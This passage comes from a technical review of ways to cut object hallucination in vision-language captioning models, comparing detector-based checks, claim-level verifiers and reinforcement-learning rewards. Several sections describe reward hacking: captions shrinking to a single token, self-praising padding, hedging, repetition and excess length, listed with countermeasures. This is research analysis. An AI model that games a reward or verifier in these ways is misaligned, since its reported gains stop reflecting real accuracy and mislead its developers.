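3. GroundingDINO and a second open-vocabulary detector, YOLO-World, look for each object. If both find it, the object counts as factual. If neither does, it counts as hallucinated. If they disagree, SENTINEL ignores the object.
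4. A sentence with a hallucinated object becomes the rejected half of a pair. A sentence with only factual objects becomes the preferred half, provided it mentions something already in the text.
5. The preferred sentence joins the text so far, and the model samples what comes next.

The parser turns "A little black cat sits on a chair next to a table" into four triples: the cat is little, the cat is black, the cat sits on the chair, and the chair is next to the table. SENTINEL then keeps only "cat", "chair" and "table". A filter based on WordNet, a dictionary database, removes nouns for things such as feelings, shapes and quantities. The pipeline needs no large language model, but it discards the cat's colour and size and both relations before it checks anything.

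### One image, step by step

The photograph from the earlier examples shows a brown dog asleep under a wooden table, with two chairs without cushions beside it. In this example, every version of the first sentence mentions only the dog and the table. Both detectors find both objects, so no version is rejected and no pair is formed. "A brown dog is asleep under a wooden table" becomes the context, and the model samples four versions of the second sentence. The detector results below are invented.

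| Sampled sentence | GroundingDINO finds | YOLO-World finds | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two chairs stand beside the table. | chair, table | chair, table | clean |
| One chair has a red cushion. | chair | chair | hallucinated |
| The dog lies on a rug. | dog, rug | dog | unused |
| Three chairs stand beside the table. | chair, table | chair, table | clean |

The sentence about the cushion becomes the rejected half of the preference pair. The first sentence can be the preferred half, because it contains no hallucination and mentions the table. The last sentence can also be preferred, even though it gives the wrong number of chairs, because SENTINEL checks only whether there is a chair. It could have counted the detectors' boxes, as Woodpecker does. If the program picks the last sentence, the model learns to prefer the sentence about three chairs to the one about the cushion, and the wrong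 count becomes part of the context for the third sentence.

Like RLAIF-V, SENTINEL is limited to preferred examples that the model has already written. If all four sentences had mentioned a cushion, there would have been no sentence without a hallucination to use as the preferred one.

### Training on single sentences

The loss is DPO with the preceding text added to the input. A shared opening cancels in DPO anyway, so the change from RLAIF-V is in the data. Each pair consists of two single sentences that diverge where the error begins, so the training signal applies to one sentence instead of a whole description.

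Peng and colleagues compared SENTINEL, which uses pairs of single sentences, with ordinary DPO on 8,600 pairs of whole captions. The hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 4.3% with single sentences and 10.1% with whole captions. However, each preferred caption was as free of hallucination as possible, and each rejected one was built entirely from hallucinated sentences. The result therefore doesn't show how SENTINEL would compare with DPO on pairs of ordinary samples.

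The choice of context had a larger effect. The rate was 14.3% when the context contained hallucinated sentences instead of clean ones, and 8.6% when it contained the model's own most probable sentences. This fits the earlier finding that one invented object makes later ones more likely, and that removing it early helps.

Style mattered less than Peng and colleagues suggest. When they had GPT-4 rewrite both halves of every pair in a different style, the rate rose from 4.3% to 4.8%, a difference of one or two descriptions out of about 300.

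### Results

For LLaVA 1.5 7B, Peng and colleagues report that the share of responses with hallucinations on Object HalBench fell by about 92%, from 52.7% to 4.3%. On AMBER, the share of mentioned objects that are wrong fell by 65%, from 8.4% to 2.9%. The share of AMBER descriptions with any hallucination fell by 59%, from 35.5% to 14.6%, which is close to the 15.7% they measured for RLAIF-V.

SENTINEL also worked on newer models, each trained on its own samples.

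| Model | Object HalBench before (%) | Object HalBench after (%) | MM-Vet before | MM-Vet after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 52.7 | 4.3 | 31.0 | 32.6 |
| LLaVA 1.5 13B | 46.0 | 3.3 | 36.0 | 36.2 |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 15.3 | 5.0 | 40.9 | 45.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6 13B | 13.7 | 4.0 | 47.8 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 15.3 | 2.3 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 14.3 | 4.8 | 62.7 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 15.0 | 4.7 | 72.0 | 72.2 |

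The newer models started with a measured hallucination rate of about 15%, which still fell by two thirds or more. All seven models ended between 2% and 5%, whatever their size or starting rate, so the remaining hallucinations may largely be errors that the detectors miss or the benchmark miscounts.

The models largely kept their general abilities. VQAv2 and TextVQA scores changed by at most 0.2 points for each of the seven models, and HallusionBench scores rose slightly for all of them. Most of the MM-Vet gains are too small to mean much.

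Peng and colleagues also report results on AMBER's yes/no questions by type. For LLaVA 1.5 7B, F1 rose by 6.3 points on existence, 4.9 on number, 3.6 on attributes, 2.9 on relations and 1.0 on actions. The training pairs never marked a number, attribute or relation as wrong, so some of the benefit seems to carry over to claims that the detectors can't check.

A general shift towards one answer could also raise these scores, as it probably did for the 7B RLAIF-V model. The overall accuracy and F1 imply a shift of only about five percentage points for SENTINEL, compared with about 31 for RLAIF-V.

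Peng and colleagues' evaluation is weak on completeness. They don't report AMBER coverage, so a reader can't tell how much of the improvement came from mentioning fewer objects. They had GPT-4o mini rate the descriptions for detail, and the average rose from 8.21 to 8.32 out of 10. But the rating prompt contains only the description, without the image, so a confident description of half the picture could score well.

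One example in the SENTINEL paper suggests that training can make a model's descriptions lose some detail. Before training, LLaVA 1.5 13B described a beach umbrella with two chairs under it, while GPT-4V mentioned one reclining chair in the same picture. After SENTINEL training, LLaVA described the umbrella at length but didn't mention any chairs.

Detector labels are cheap, but SENTINEL needs many of them. With 2,000 training pairs, its hallucination rate on Object HalBench was still 39.0%. Peng and colleagues compare this with 12.2% for RLHF-V, which used 1,400 human corrections. Xiao and colleagues also list 12.2% for RLHF-V's own model, so the two methods may have started from different models. Detector labels also combine well with other data. Adding 6,000 SENTINEL pairs to those from HA-DPO, which used GPT-4 to rewrite answers, reduced HA-DPO's rate from 37.0% to 8.0%.

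Anyone repeating the work will find two learning rates for the 7B model, $2\times10^{-7}$ in the main text and $2\times10^{-6}$ in the supplement.

### Why two detectors work better than one

Peng and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.5 7B on labels from different detectors.

| Detector | Object HalBench, answers (%) | Object HalBench, mentions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OmDet | 19.3 | 9.9 |
| GroundingDINO | 14.3 | 7.7 |
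| YOLO-World | 12.3 | 6.9 |
| GroundingDINO and YOLO-World | 6.6 | 3.8 |

OmDet often detected objects that weren't in the image. The two-detector result differs from the main result of 4.3%, and Peng and colleagues don't explain why. With about 300 descriptions, the difference could be due to chance.

Most objects mentioned in captions are real, so a detector with even a modest miss rate will wrongly reject many of them. A second detector helps reduce these errors. Suppose a caption model mentions 100 objects, of which 80 are real and 20 invented. A detector that misses 20% of real objects and accepts 10% of invented ones will reject 16 real objects and 18 invented ones, so nearly half of its rejections are wrong. If a second detector is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, both will reject about 3 real objects and 16 invented ones, so more than 80% of their joint rejections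 are right. However, they will disagree on about 29 objects, which get no label.

In another test, the hallucination rate was 4.3% when SENTINEL ignored the disputed objects, 8.3% when it counted them as hallucinated, and 10.3% when it counted them as factual. Counting them as factual also lets invented objects into the context, where they make further hallucinations more likely.

Detectors' errors are correlated. A spoon half hidden by a napkin is hard for both of SENTINEL's detectors to spot, and when both miss it, SENTINEL trains the model not to mention a spoon that is there.

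### Detectors against vision-language verifiers

The main argument for detectors is that their mistakes differ from the language model's. Vision-language models often confirm objects they invented when asked about them separately, and the influence of their earlier caption explains only a small part of this. Wang and Lai found that when the question included the caption, the chance that a real object outscored an invented one fell by only 0.6 to 2.7 percentage points. The model therefore seems to misread the image, or to expect certain objects in that kind of scene. A separate detector was trained on different data and may not repeat the error, though Woodpecker's results suggest that objects likely to appear in a scene can mislead detectors too.

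Detectors also take little compute to run. One pass can search for several objects, whereas RLAIF-V's verifier needed a separate question for each claim and had 34 billion parameters in the main 7B experiment.

Object detectors can't check many claims about an image, such as whether a man is waving or shielding his eyes, whether a sign reads "Exit", or whether a cup is behind or in front of a plate. An open-vocabulary detector accepts a phrase such as "red cushion", but Woodpecker, UniHD and SENTINEL give it only object names.

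Another difficulty is that a detector reports an object only if its confidence score passes a threshold. A high threshold rejects small or unusual objects that are present, and a low one accepts a dark patch as a bag. A single setting is unlikely to suit both a bus and a button. Yin and colleagues kept GroundingDINO's default values, and Peng and colleagues compared detectors but not thresholds. Woodpecker rejected about a fifth of the objects present even among COCO's 80 everyday categories, so the share is probably higher for rarer ones.

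Extracting nouns from sentences also causes errors, because mentioning an object doesn't always mean claiming that it is present. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, collected cases such as "a bench for people to sit on", "no cars are visible" and "possibly a remote control". If a checker looks for people, cars and a remote control and finds none, it reports three hallucinations even though the caption made no false claims.

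This matters more for current models because they invent fewer objects and use such phrases more often. Hsu and colleagues found that 1.3% of LLaVA 1.5's object mentions made no claim that the object was present, compared with 5.0% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B. Among the mentions that did make that claim, 28.2% were hallucinated for LLaVA 1.5 and 6.6% for Qwen2.5-VL. Out of 1,000 mentions by Qwen2.5-VL, about 63 would be hallucinations and 50 would make no claim. CHAIR wrongly counts about half of the mentions without a claim as hallucinations. If a checker made the same mistake but caught every real hallucination, more than a quarter of the hallucinations it reported for Qwen2.5-VL would be false, compared with about 2% for LLaVA 1.5.

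Hsu and colleagues tested caption metrics and detectors that use a model's internal signals, not object detectors such as GroundingDINO. But SENTINEL's parser rules have no step for negation or hedging, so its training may discourage a model from writing "no cars are visible" or "possibly a remote control". Woodpecker's prompt partly avoids this problem by asking only for objects that the sentence treats as certain to exist. Splitting an answer into full claims avoids more of the problem, because a claim such as "There are no cars" keeps its negation and a vision-language model can judge it.

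Yin and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison in an experiment on MME. They corrected a dummy model that answers "yes" to everything, using the detector alone, BLIP-2 alone, and both. The detector produced most of the improvement on existence and counting, and BLIP-2 produced the improvement on colour. But Woodpecker's prompt forbids asking BLIP-2 about existence or number, so the experiment didn't compare BLIP-2 with the detector on those tasks. The UniHD experiment tested the same claims with and without tools, but used GPT-4V to judge them both times.

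A fair test would have people label a set of object claims, then run both a detector and a vision-language verifier on every claim. The most useful claims would be those about invented objects that the model accepts when asked, because a detector would be worth adding to the pipeline only if it caught them.

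## Claim checks as rewards during reinforcement learning (from 2025)

RLAIF-V and SENTINEL finish checking claims before they train a model on the results, but reinforcement learning needs a reward for every new answer the model produces during training. A system can run the claim checks on each new answer or train a reward model on earlier checks to predict the results. Checking eight captions with 30 claims each takes 240 verdicts, while a reward model scores each caption in one pass. FGAIF already used reward models this way in 2024.

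A model can exploit a verifier's mistakes more easily when they affect rewards during training than when they affect stored pairs. A stored pair contains only what the model wrote before that round of training, so the model can't adapt to the verifier's mistakes within the round. In reinforcement learning, a mistake that raises the reward makes the same kind of sentence more common in later answers, where it earns the reward again. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the model gains reward without improving at what the reward is supposed to measure.

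GRPO can turn a tiny mistake into a strong training signal because it divides by the standard deviation of rewards within the group. Suppose the verifier accepts 8 of 10 claims in each of seven captions, so each gets a reward of 0.80. An eighth caption is the same except for an added sentence about soft lighting, a claim the verifier accepts for almost any picture. Its reward is 9/11, or about 0.82. After normalization, the eighth caption gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38, the same values they would get if the eighth had scored 1.00.

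### FeedQuill: separate rewards for accuracy and detail

Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Painting with Words*, presented FeedQuill, a method from ByteDance that rewards captions for how much they mention as well as for accuracy. It has six steps:

1. Vision-language models write several captions for each image, with a different random seed each time.
2. A language model splits each caption, sentence by sentence, into "primitive information units". These are atomic claims under another name.
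3. Several open vision-language models, including LLaVA-NeXT, receive the image and one unit at a time and say whether it is correct. FeedQuill combines their answers into a single verdict.
4. The captions form two sets of preference pairs. One set prefers the caption with the larger share of correct units, and the other prefers the caption with more units.
5. Each set trains its own reward model.
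6. PPO trains the captioning model on 100,000 images, using the sum of the two scores.

The final reward for a caption $y$ is

$$r(y) = r_p(y) + 0.5\,r_n(y)$$

where $r_p$ is the score from the accuracy model and $r_n$ is the score from the model trained on the number of units. The second set of pairs counts all units, true or false. An appendix to the paper describes it as the number of "valid statements", but the definition in the main text includes no such check. FeedQuill therefore rewards correct detail only through the sum. A true detail raises $r_n$ at no cost to $r_p$, while a false one raises $r_n$ and lowers $r_p$.

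### How accuracy alone favours a one-line caption

In the dog photograph from the earlier examples, neither of the two chairs has a cushion. Suppose a reference description of the photograph lists ten facts: eight about the dog, the table and the chairs, one about the tiled floor and one about a window. Precision is the share of a caption's claims that are correct, and recall is the share of the reference facts that the caption covers.

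| Caption | Claims | Correct claims | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "There is a dog." | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| B: "A brown dog is asleep under a wooden table. Two chairs with red cushions stand beside the table." | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C: "There is a dog. There is an animal. There is a pet." | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Rewarding precision alone ranks A and C above B, so training would make one-line captions more common. Rewarding the number of claims ranks B first, but it also ranks C above A because C repeats its claims, and a caption with twenty invented objects would score higher than all three. Adding precision and recall gives B a score of 1.60 and the others 1.10. Recall requires a reference description for every training image, and FeedQuill avoids this requirement by counting units.

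Ye, Zeng and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.5 with each reward separately and with both. Higher scores are better on LLaVA Bench and on DeCapBench, their own test of detailed captions.

| Reward | 7B, DeCapBench | 7B, LLaVA Bench | 13B, DeCapBench | 13B, LLaVA Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.5 | 65.3 | 25.6 | 72.8 |
| Accuracy only | 25.2 | 67.3 | 26.2 | 74.3 |
| Number of units only | 10.0 | 46.2 | 15.1 | 56.9 |
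| Both | 34.5 | 76.0 | 37.7 | 78.3 |

The accuracy reward alone barely improved the captions, and the count reward alone made them much worse. Using both worked much better than using either alone. The experiment doesn't include caption lengths or hallucination rates for each variant, so it is unclear whether the accuracy-only model made fewer mistakes, wrote less, or both.

### DeCapBench and FeedQuill's gains

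DeCapBench uses 400 images with long descriptions that people wrote or corrected. A language model splits the tested caption into units and compares them with the units of the human description, and GPT-4o checks each one against the image. If $P$ is the set of units in the caption, $P_{\text{true}}$ the correct ones, $O$ the units of the human description and $Q$ the overlap between $P$ and $O$, the two parts of the score are:

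$$s_p = \frac{|P_{\text{true}}|}{|P|} \qquad s_r = \frac{|Q| + |P_{\text{true}}\setminus Q|}{|O| + |P_{\text{true}}\setminus Q|}$$

The term $P_{\text{true}}\setminus Q$ stands for correct details that the human description lacks, which count in the caption's favour. If caption B also mentioned a shadow that was in the image but not in the human description, its recall would rise from 8/10 to 9/11. The final score, DCScore, averages two F1 scores, one over all units and one over descriptive units only.

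On 500 captions, DCScore had a Pearson correlation of 0.66 with human ratings. The next best metric reached 0.42, while RLAIF-V's scoring method reached 0.35 and FaithScore 0.19. FaithScore had reached 0.48 in its own paper, on different captions and a different kind of rating, so these figures depend heavily on the test. The DCScore paper gives the number of annotators as "X", apparently a placeholder. In a separate comparison of 13 models, the DeCapBench ranking correlated at 0.90 with a ranking from public votes on image descriptions.

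FeedQuill reduced object hallucination in LLaVA 1.5 7B about as much as RLAIF-V did, while producing fuller captions.

| LLaVA 1.5 7B | Answers with a hallucinated object (%) | mmHal-V score (higher is better) | DeCapBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.8 | 1.85 | 24.5 |
| RLAIF-V | 8.5 | 2.59 | 28.2 |
| FeedQuill | 5.1 | 2.60 | 34.5 |

The 8.5% for RLAIF-V matches the figure Yu and colleagues published in 2024, so it may come from their paper rather than a new test. The score on mmHal-V, a variant of MMHal-Bench, rose from 1.85 to 2.60, a relative increase of 40.5%, which the introduction to the FeedQuill paper incorrectly describes as a fall in hallucinations.

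The gain on DeCapBench isn't fully independent evidence, because DeCapBench splits captions into claims and checks them much as the training does. FeedQuill raised a newer model, LLaVA-OneVision 7B, from 43.5 to 55.7 on DeCapBench, just above GPT-4o's 53.4. On WildVision, a test built around human preferences, the same model scored 59.6 and GPT-4o scored 89.4. Its mmHal-V score rose only from 2.94 to 3.10.

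Ye, Zeng and colleagues also varied the source of the captions in the preference pairs. With captions from LLaVA 1.5 13B alone, the trained 13B model scored 26.3 on DeCapBench, hardly better than without training. With captions from other models alone, it scored 34.8 but did worse on mmHal-V (2.53 against 2.74). These results partly contradict RLAIF-V's argument for sampling captions under the same conditions. Such captions probably differ too little in length and detail for a reward model to learn what a fuller caption looks like.

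Reward models also make mistakes that a policy model can exploit. Across six preference datasets from other projects, FeedQuill's reward model chose the preferred answer 75% of the time. A reward model trained on RLAIF-V's pairs did so 64.5% of the time, and it did no better than guessing on the human corrections in RLHF-V.

### CapRL's case against model judges

In *CapRL*, Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025) reward a caption for being useful, meaning that someone who can't see the image can answer questions about it after reading the caption. They argue that the reward shouldn't depend at all on a vision-language model's rating of the caption.

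To prepare the questions, Qwen2.5-VL 72B writes five multiple-choice questions about each image. A smaller model then tries to answer them with and without the image, and CapRL keeps those that it usually gets right with the image and wrong without it. This leaves about 75,000 images. During training, Qwen2.5-VL 3B writes a group of captions for an image, and a text-only language model answers the questions from each caption. The reward is the share of correct answers:

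$$R(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{\text{answer to question } q_k \text{ from caption } c \text{ is correct}\}$$

$N$ is the number of questions drawn, with repeats allowed and the options shuffled each time. GRPO then updates the captioning model.

Xing and colleagues compared this with two judge models that were given the image and scored each caption from 1 to 5. The judges were UnifiedReward, a reward model with 3 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-VL 3B. The results come from Prism, a framework in which a text-only model answers benchmark questions from the captions.

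| Captioning model | ChartQA | MMStar | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, no training | 65.6 | 46.4 | 39.9 |
| Trained with UnifiedReward as judge | 54.9 | 45.4 | 38.4 |
| Trained with Qwen2.5-VL 3B as judge | 71.4 | 47.7 | 42.5 |
| Trained with CapRL | 80.5 | 55.0 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B, no training | 80.2 | 55.0 | 48.3 |

With UnifiedReward as the judge, captions kept getting shorter until the model wrote only ":description". Xing and colleagues attribute this to the judge's training on short captions from image-generation datasets. The 54.9% score on ChartQA must come from a checkpoint before that collapse, because a one-word caption doesn't contain enough information to answer half the questions about a chart.

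Qwen2.5-VL had the opposite bias, toward long captions. In one example, the trained model described a bar chart and then added several paragraphs about how thorough and well structured its description was. Captions still improved under this judge by an average of 2.6 points, compared with 8.4 for CapRL.

Xing and colleagues conclude that such rewards are "fundamentally unreliable", which is stronger than their evidence supports. In *CapRL++*, a later version of the work that adds video, Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026) write only that these rewards "can be unreliable in practice". Their video experiment fits the milder wording better. Training with a Qwen3-VL judge raised the average score from 41.2 to 44.7, more than half of the gain from CapRL++, which reached 47.5.

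The comparison also favours CapRL because Prism tests captions in almost the same way that CapRL rewards them. CapRL also had the advantage of questions and answers from a model with 72 billion parameters, while both judges had 3 billion.

### Useful captions can still contain false statements

CapRL's reward penalizes a false statement only if it leads the text-only model to a wrong answer. If the questions about the dog photograph concern the dog's colour and the number of chairs, a caption that invents a red cushion loses no reward. The method needs very few questions for most images. In a test on 20,000 images, one question per image raised the average score on five benchmarks from 40.6 to 48.0, and three raised it to 48.5. This suggests that the reward mainly teaches the model to write thorough captions, which help answer whatever question is asked.

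The results for CapRL++ agree with this. On an image-caption test that scores coverage and factuality separately, coverage rose from 59.3 to 73.7 but factuality only from 79.3 to 80.5. For video, precision fell while recall rose:

| Video test | Recall before (%) | Recall after (%) | Precision before (%) | Precision after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-1K | 33.4 | 45.4 | 89.4 | 82.3 |
| CaReBench, actions | 23.9 | 40.6 | 81.5 | 70.5 |
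| CaReBench, objects | 29.9 | 54.8 | 80.3 | 70.6 |

Yang, Xing and colleagues point out that some statements counted as wrong are valid details missing from the reference captions. They also acknowledge that longer captions bring occasional hallucinations. A fall of seven to eleven points in precision is a poor result for someone who wants fewer false statements, even if gaps in the references explain part of it.

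The policy model exploited this reward too, by writing longer captions, which contain answers to more questions. Without a length penalty, over 30% of the video model's captions grew so long that the system cut them off. CapRL++ therefore gives full credit for length up to 2,048 tokens and reduces that credit to zero at 3,072.

*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) tested the published CapRL model on other measures. CapRL scored 12.6 points higher than the untrained model on CaptionQA, which tests how useful captions are for answering questions, but 16.6 points lower on CapArena, which compares captions as whole texts. The average caption length also grew from 131 to 403. *CCCaption* (2026) likewise lists overly verbose descriptions and severe hallucinations among the problems reinforcement learning has brought to captioning.

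### Whether the objection applies to claim checks

Both of CapRL's judges scored each caption as a whole. Open models had already done this poorly in the 2024 tests of judges and in RLAIF-V's comparison. CapRL confirms that weakness under the greater pressure of reinforcement learning, but it did not test a judge that checks claims one at a time.

Claim checks would probably have prevented the collapse to ":description", as long as a caption without claims doesn't get the full reward. They would also have rewarded self-praise less, since a splitter that discards opinions would discard most of it.

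*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) is the most direct test of the difference between scoring whole captions and comparing their claims. It trains Qwen3-VL 32B with GRPO on 10,000 images and uses the same judge for both methods, Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The judge either scores whole captions from 0 to 10 or compares each new caption with a reference caption. In the comparison, it lists the points on which the captions differ, checks each against the image, and records the type and severity of any error in either caption. Omitting an important detail counts as an error, so the reward covers omissions as well as hallucinations.

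If the judge finds $D$ differences, and $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the severity-weighted errors of the new caption and the reference, the method can use either of two rewards:

$$R_{\text{actor}} = 1 - \frac{E_A}{W_{\max}D} \qquad R_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{E_A - E_B}{W_{\max}D}$$

$W_{\max}$ is the weight of the most severe kind of error. Suppose it is 3 and there are four differences. If the new caption has one severe error (weight 3) and one minor error (weight 1), and the reference has one error of weight 2, then $R_{\text{actor}}$ is $1 - 4/12 = 0.67$ and $R_{\text{rel}}$ is $0.5 - 0.5 \times 2/12 = 0.42$.

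Whole-caption scores quickly reduced hallucination, but the captions became much shorter and left out more facts, especially when the judge had no reference caption. With $R_{\text{actor}}$, hallucination fell steadily without a large increase in missing facts. $R_{\text{rel}}$ produced the longest captions and kept missing facts low. One of the whole-caption judges also received the reference, so access to a reference can't explain the whole difference.

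This is good evidence that claim-level rewards are harder to exploit by writing less. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, because Gemini also wrote the reference captions and judged the final test. If Gemini wrongly accepts a certain kind of false claim, training will encourage such claims and the test will miss them. The experiment also doesn't show how well an open verifier would perform. The best evidence for that still comes from FGAIF, where claim-based rewards from an open verifier worked much better than a single score for the whole answer.

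*Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026) found a similar advantage for detailed feedback. A reward that scored individual items and the parts of the caption that supported them worked better than a single checklist score for the whole caption. The method also uses separate rewards for the middle and end of a caption. Without the middle reward, the hallucination measure rose from 0.364 to 0.421 in the second quarter of the caption and from 0.344 to 0.408 in the third.

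### New ways to earn the reward

Claim-level rewards have loopholes of their own, and the 2026 methods include specific countermeasures.

| Way to gain reward | Why it works | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Say almost nothing | few claims, few errors | *ClaimDiff-RL* gives a neutral reward if the judge finds no differences; BalCapRL adds recall and a minimum length |
| Repeat facts | every repeat is another correct claim | *ClaimDiff-RL* counts repetition as an error |
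| Hedge ("possibly a cat") | the claim is hard to refute | *ClaimDiff-RL* counts hedging as an error if the image is clear, and lowers the reward for frequent hedging |
| Comment instead of describing | vague remarks are rarely false | BalCapRL credits only things that a person could point to in the image |
| Write at great length | more text covers more reference facts | BalCapRL sets a maximum length |

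A caption can include some expressions of doubt without a penalty for hedging, and longer captions can include more. Any beyond that lower the reward, even when the picture is unclear. A model trained this way may learn to state a guess as a fact.

BalCapRL, developed at Apple, has three rewards: precision, recall against captions by GPT-5 mini, and a score for writing quality. The writing reward is zero if the caption is too short or too long compared with the reference. Unlike FeedQuill, BalCapRL computes precision and recall directly for each new caption instead of training reward models.

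Adding precision and recall before GRPO normalizes them can hide useful differences between captions. Suppose three captions have precision and recall of 0.9 and 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5, and 0.8 and 0.1. The first two have the same total, 1.2, so ordinary GRPO gives them the same advantage. BalCapRL normalizes each reward within the group before adding them, which gives the three captions +1.22, 0 and −1.22. The most accurate caption comes first because precision varied less than recall in this group, so a difference of 0.1 in precision counts for more than the same difference in recall. If recall had varied less, recall would have counted for more.

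| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average caption length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| CapRL | 48.6 | 82.6 | −50.6 | 403 |
| BalCapRL | 50.8 | 75.0 | −3.8 | 175 |

BalCapRL improved on all three measures with only slightly longer captions, but CapRL kept a clear lead on the kind of test it trains for. On LLaVA 1.5 7B, BalCapRL reached a DCScore of 36.6 against FeedQuill's 34.5. BalCapRL learned from newer reference captions, so its small lead doesn't show that direct checks are better than reward models.

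*Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also combines precision and recall, using Qwen models to split video captions into claims and check them. It compares a claim with the reference only after the verifier has accepted it, so an unsupported claim can't earn credit for coverage.

These countermeasures mostly stop a model from avoiding checkable claims or padding its captions. They do little about a specific false claim that the verifier accepts as true, such as a wrong count of chairs, because the claim is short, definite and easy to identify.

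## Verifiers trained for the task and the errors they miss

Most of the verifiers described so far are general vision-language models that receive a claim in a prompt. A developer can instead train a model to judge, which takes labelled examples but may let a small model replace a large one. HSA-DPO's detector was an early example. Later in 2024, Xiong, Wang and colleagues released *LLaVA-Critic*, an open model that judges answers to many kinds of request. They fine-tuned the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-OneVision on 113,000 judgments with written reasons. GPT-4o scored the single answers, and GPT-4V and people provided the preferences between answers.

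Training helped the smaller model most. On Chen, Chen and colleagues' test of judges, the smaller model's correlation with human scores rose from 0.15 to 0.31, and its agreement with people on pairs without ties rose from 55% to 69%. The 72B model's agreement on pairs rose only from 70% to 72%.

LLaVA-Critic grades whole answers, and its feedback reduced hallucination much less than claim checks did. Xiong and colleagues used it to train LLaVA 1.5 7B, whose MMHal-Bench score rose from 1.94 to 2.07. The RLAIF-V model, trained with claim checks, scored 3.04 on the same test, though it was trained on 3.6 times as many prompts and lost more of its general ability.

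A 2026 competition to mark the hallucinated characters in answers about images allowed a more direct comparison of training with prompting. Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026), in *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, entered several open models and tested one of them, Gemma 4, both after fine-tuning on human annotations and with only six worked examples in its prompt. Averaged over four languages, the correlation between Gemma's confidence and the share of annotators who marked each character was 0.43 with prompting and 0.47 after fine-tuning. The overlap between Gemma's marks and the annotators' rose only from 0.42 to 0.43. Fine-tuning seems to have improved Gemma's confidence estimates more than its ability to find errors.

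### A verifier that can abstain

A well-judged confidence is useful if the verifier can pass difficult claims to something better. *OmniHallu* presents a system of this kind. Without the trained verifier, it checks an answer about an image in three steps:

1. GPT-4.1 splits the answer into claims.
2. For a claim about an object, the detector Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro searches the image. For other claims, Qwen2.5-VL 72B, InternVL2.5 78B and GPT-4.1 each give a judgment, and the majority wins.
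3. GPT-5.2 receives the votes and the evidence and gives the final label with a reason.

This takes about 15 seconds and $0.12 per answer. To save most of that time and money, a small verifier based on Qwen2.5-VL 7B judges each claim before the experts do. It answers "supported", "unsupported" or "abstain". A judgment with a probability above 0.85 is final, and the experts check the rest.

The verifier learns through GRPO, with eight sampled judgments per claim and the reward

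$$R = 1.0\,R_{\text{lab}} + 0.7\,R_{\text{ev}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{cal}}$$

- $R_{\text{lab}}$ rewards a judgment that matches the human label.
- $R_{\text{ev}}$ rewards agreement with the experts' joint verdict.
- $R_{\text{cal}}$ penalizes high confidence when the experts disagree with each other.

*OmniHallu* doesn't give the exact form of these terms, which matters. Suppose $R_{\text{lab}}$ and $R_{\text{ev}}$ are each 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. When the experts are right, a correct judgment earns 1.7 and a wrong one earns 0. When the experts are wrong, a correct judgment still earns more, 1.0 against 0.7. GRPO's normalization would then remove the difference in size between these two gaps, so agreement with the experts could hardly affect the choice between "supported" and "unsupported". But it had a large effect in the experiments, so the real terms must be more graded or must affect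 training through the abstentions. The paper also doesn't give the reward for abstaining. If it were zero, training would give the verifier no incentive to abstain, because a guess has some chance of earning more.

### Three claims about the dog photograph

The photograph from the earlier examples has two chairs beside a wooden table. The probabilities below are invented.

| Claim | Supported | Unsupported | Abstain | Result |
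|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a dog. | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 | accepted at once |
| The table is wooden. | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.18 | passed to the experts |
| There are three chairs. | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | accepted at once, wrongly |

Checking the claim about the dog takes one short call to a small model. The claim about the table's material concerns an attribute, so the three large models judge it. If two of them find it supported and one doesn't, GPT-5.2 receives the two-to-one vote along with each model's evidence, and would probably accept the claim.

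The experts never receive the claim about the chairs. A stricter threshold may not reduce such errors much. Wang and Lai found that when a model confirms an object it invented, its probabilities overlap with those for real objects, so no threshold separates the two. They tested models without this kind of training, but OmniHallu's penalty for overconfidence applies only when the experts disagree, so it does not address a false claim that all of them accept.

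### Accuracy and savings

*OmniHallu* compares several ways to train and use the verifier.

| Set-up | Macro-F1 | Samples that need the experts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone, trained by imitation | 71.42 | 0 |
| Verifier alone, trained with DPO | 76.85 | 0 |
| Verifier alone, trained with GRPO | 78.94 | 0 |
| Verifier first, experts for uncertain claims | 80.52 | 34.2 |
| Verifier used to weight the experts' votes | 83.15 | 100 |

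The table isn't labelled with the tasks it covers. OmniHallu also handles video, audio and generated media, but the table's figures seem to be for text about images, where the full system scored 82.95. Qwen2.5-VL can't take audio, and the paper describes the loss from using the verifier first as minimal, both of which fit this reading. If they are for that task, the verifier alone scores four points lower than the full system, and the combined set-up scores 2.4 points lower.

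The combined set-up cuts the estimated time from 15 seconds to 6 and the cost from $0.12 to $0.05. Calls to outside models fall by 66%, from 5–8 per answer to 1.7–2.8. These reduced counts are simply about 34% of the originals and seem to leave out the GPT-4.1 call that splits every answer into claims, which the verifier can't replace.

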